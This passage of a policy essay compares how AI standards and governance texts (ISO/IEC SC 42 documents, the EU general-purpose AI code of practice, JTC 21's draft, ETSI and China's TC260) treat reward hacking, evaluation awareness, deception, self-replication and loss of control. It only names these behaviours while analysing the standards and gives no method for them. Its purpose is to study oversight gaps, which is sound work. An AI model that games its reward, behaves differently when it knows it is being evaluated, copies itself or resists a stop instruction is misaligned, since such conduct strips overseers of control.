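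The timing explanation can be tested. Reward hacking and test awareness had both appeared in widely used models by late 2026, so if timing explains the differences, every standards body should list them in its next revisions, whatever its field. If ETSI's next threat ontology lists them only as tricks that an attacker might exploit, timing will look like a poor explanation.

### One subcommittee, two documents

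SC 42 published ISO/IEC 23894, its guidance on managing AI risk, in February 2023. Eleven months later it published TR 5469, its report on functional safety. The same subcommittee, whose members were countries, approved both documents, and no law required either. The guidance contains nothing specific to AI on an organisation's strategy and objectives, while the report describes how a system can get a high reward in a dangerous way.

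The body, its form of membership and its legal position were the same for both documents, so none of these can explain the difference. The dates are too close together to explain much of it either. But the documents build on different standards. The first applies ISO 31000 to AI. Under that standard, the manager's task is to protect an organisation's objectives, and a risk register can be complete without describing how a model learns. The second builds on IEC 61508, which requires engineers to work out how a component could behave dangerously. For a trained model, that leads fairly directly to the training data and the reward.

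This supports a narrower form of the home-field argument, in which the parent document matters more than the organisation. SC 42's field is information technology in both cases, so a tendency among IT people to overlook wrong goals can't explain the difference. The narrower argument would also explain why IEEE published both a method for eliciting human values and a fail-safe standard built around malfunctions.

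Other differences between the two documents still confound the comparison. The same subcommittee produced both, but functional safety engineers helped with the second, so different people were involved. The documents also have different readers, and a manager may have no use for a paragraph on reward functions. Unfamiliar ideas are easy to include in a technical report because it sets no requirements. It would help to know who proposed the passage on reward hacking, and whether anyone proposed something similar for the risk guidance and had it rejected, but standards bodies don't normally publish those records.

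### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate route for the largest models. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice, which model providers can follow to show that they meet their duties until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the working groups. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part.

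The final code, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. It names loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible origins of loss of control. The capabilities it says providers should consider include a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. A provider that signed the code and ignored loss of control would clearly not be following it, which gives an assessor a much stronger position than anything in JTC 21's draft on risk management does.

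The code and JTC 21's draft support the same law, the AI Act, but their legal tasks differed. The Act requires providers of the models the code covers to deal with "systemic" risks, and one of its recitals mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, as well as models that copy themselves. The Act therefore gave the code's drafters the subject, while JTC 21's task was to cover high-risk systems in view of their intended purpose. The Act's existence can't explain why the code names the risk and the draft doesn't, since both texts support it. Nor can the state of knowledge in 2025, since JTC 21 was working on its draft when the code appeared.

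The legal mandate may explain the whole difference, but Recital 73 is a reason to doubt that. It mentions constraints that a system cannot override, so JTC 21's mandate also touched on control, yet only the code's drafters made control a central subject. Bengio had been warning publicly about loss of control for some time, whereas JTC 21's drafters were working from standards for products that don't resist their users.

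The code is also evidence against explaining the differences by corporate influence alone. In January 2025, before the code was final, Corporate Europe Observatory feared that its drafting would be at least as friendly to industry as the standards process, partly because model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Companies did have privileged access, but the final code still named loss of control as a risk.

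The procedure could have mattered as much as the people. The code's chairs consulted widely but drafted the text themselves, so they could keep a passage that some participants disliked. In a standards committee, sustained opposition can block a text, and something similar may have held up IEEE's chapter on superintelligence. Bengio and his colleagues might well have produced something much closer to prEN 18228 if they'd had to get JTC 21 to agree to each line. Because the task, the drafters and the procedure all differed, the comparison can't show which of them explains the difference in the texts.

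### A security committee that names loss of control

China's TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, has nearly the same home field as ETSI's committee on securing AI. In September 2024 it published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control part of its guiding principles.

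ETSI's 2025 ontology, by contrast, still sets aside AI with the full range of human abilities as decades away. Two groups of security specialists considered the same technology at about the same time, and one of them wrote about AI that turns against its operators without an attacker. A background in cybersecurity evidently doesn't stop a committee from naming that risk, so this case contradicts the strong form of the home-field argument, in which the field decides what a committee can recognise.

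A weaker form of the argument still holds, because the two committees differ in almost everything else. TC260 works under the direction of the Chinese authorities, and the government had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. TC260 therefore had good reason to include the subject, whatever its engineers would have chosen. ETSI answers to its members, and no comparable authority had asked it to consider loss of control. The Chinese case is therefore better evidence that a mandate can shape what a committee covers than that security engineers are open to new subjects.

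The framework is also a policy document, not a technical standard. TC260's 2025 national standard for generative AI services, which companies can base their security assessments on, lists 31 risks. Most concern illegal or discriminatory content, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Loss of control is not on the list, so a company can follow the standard without checking whether its model would obey an instruction to stop.
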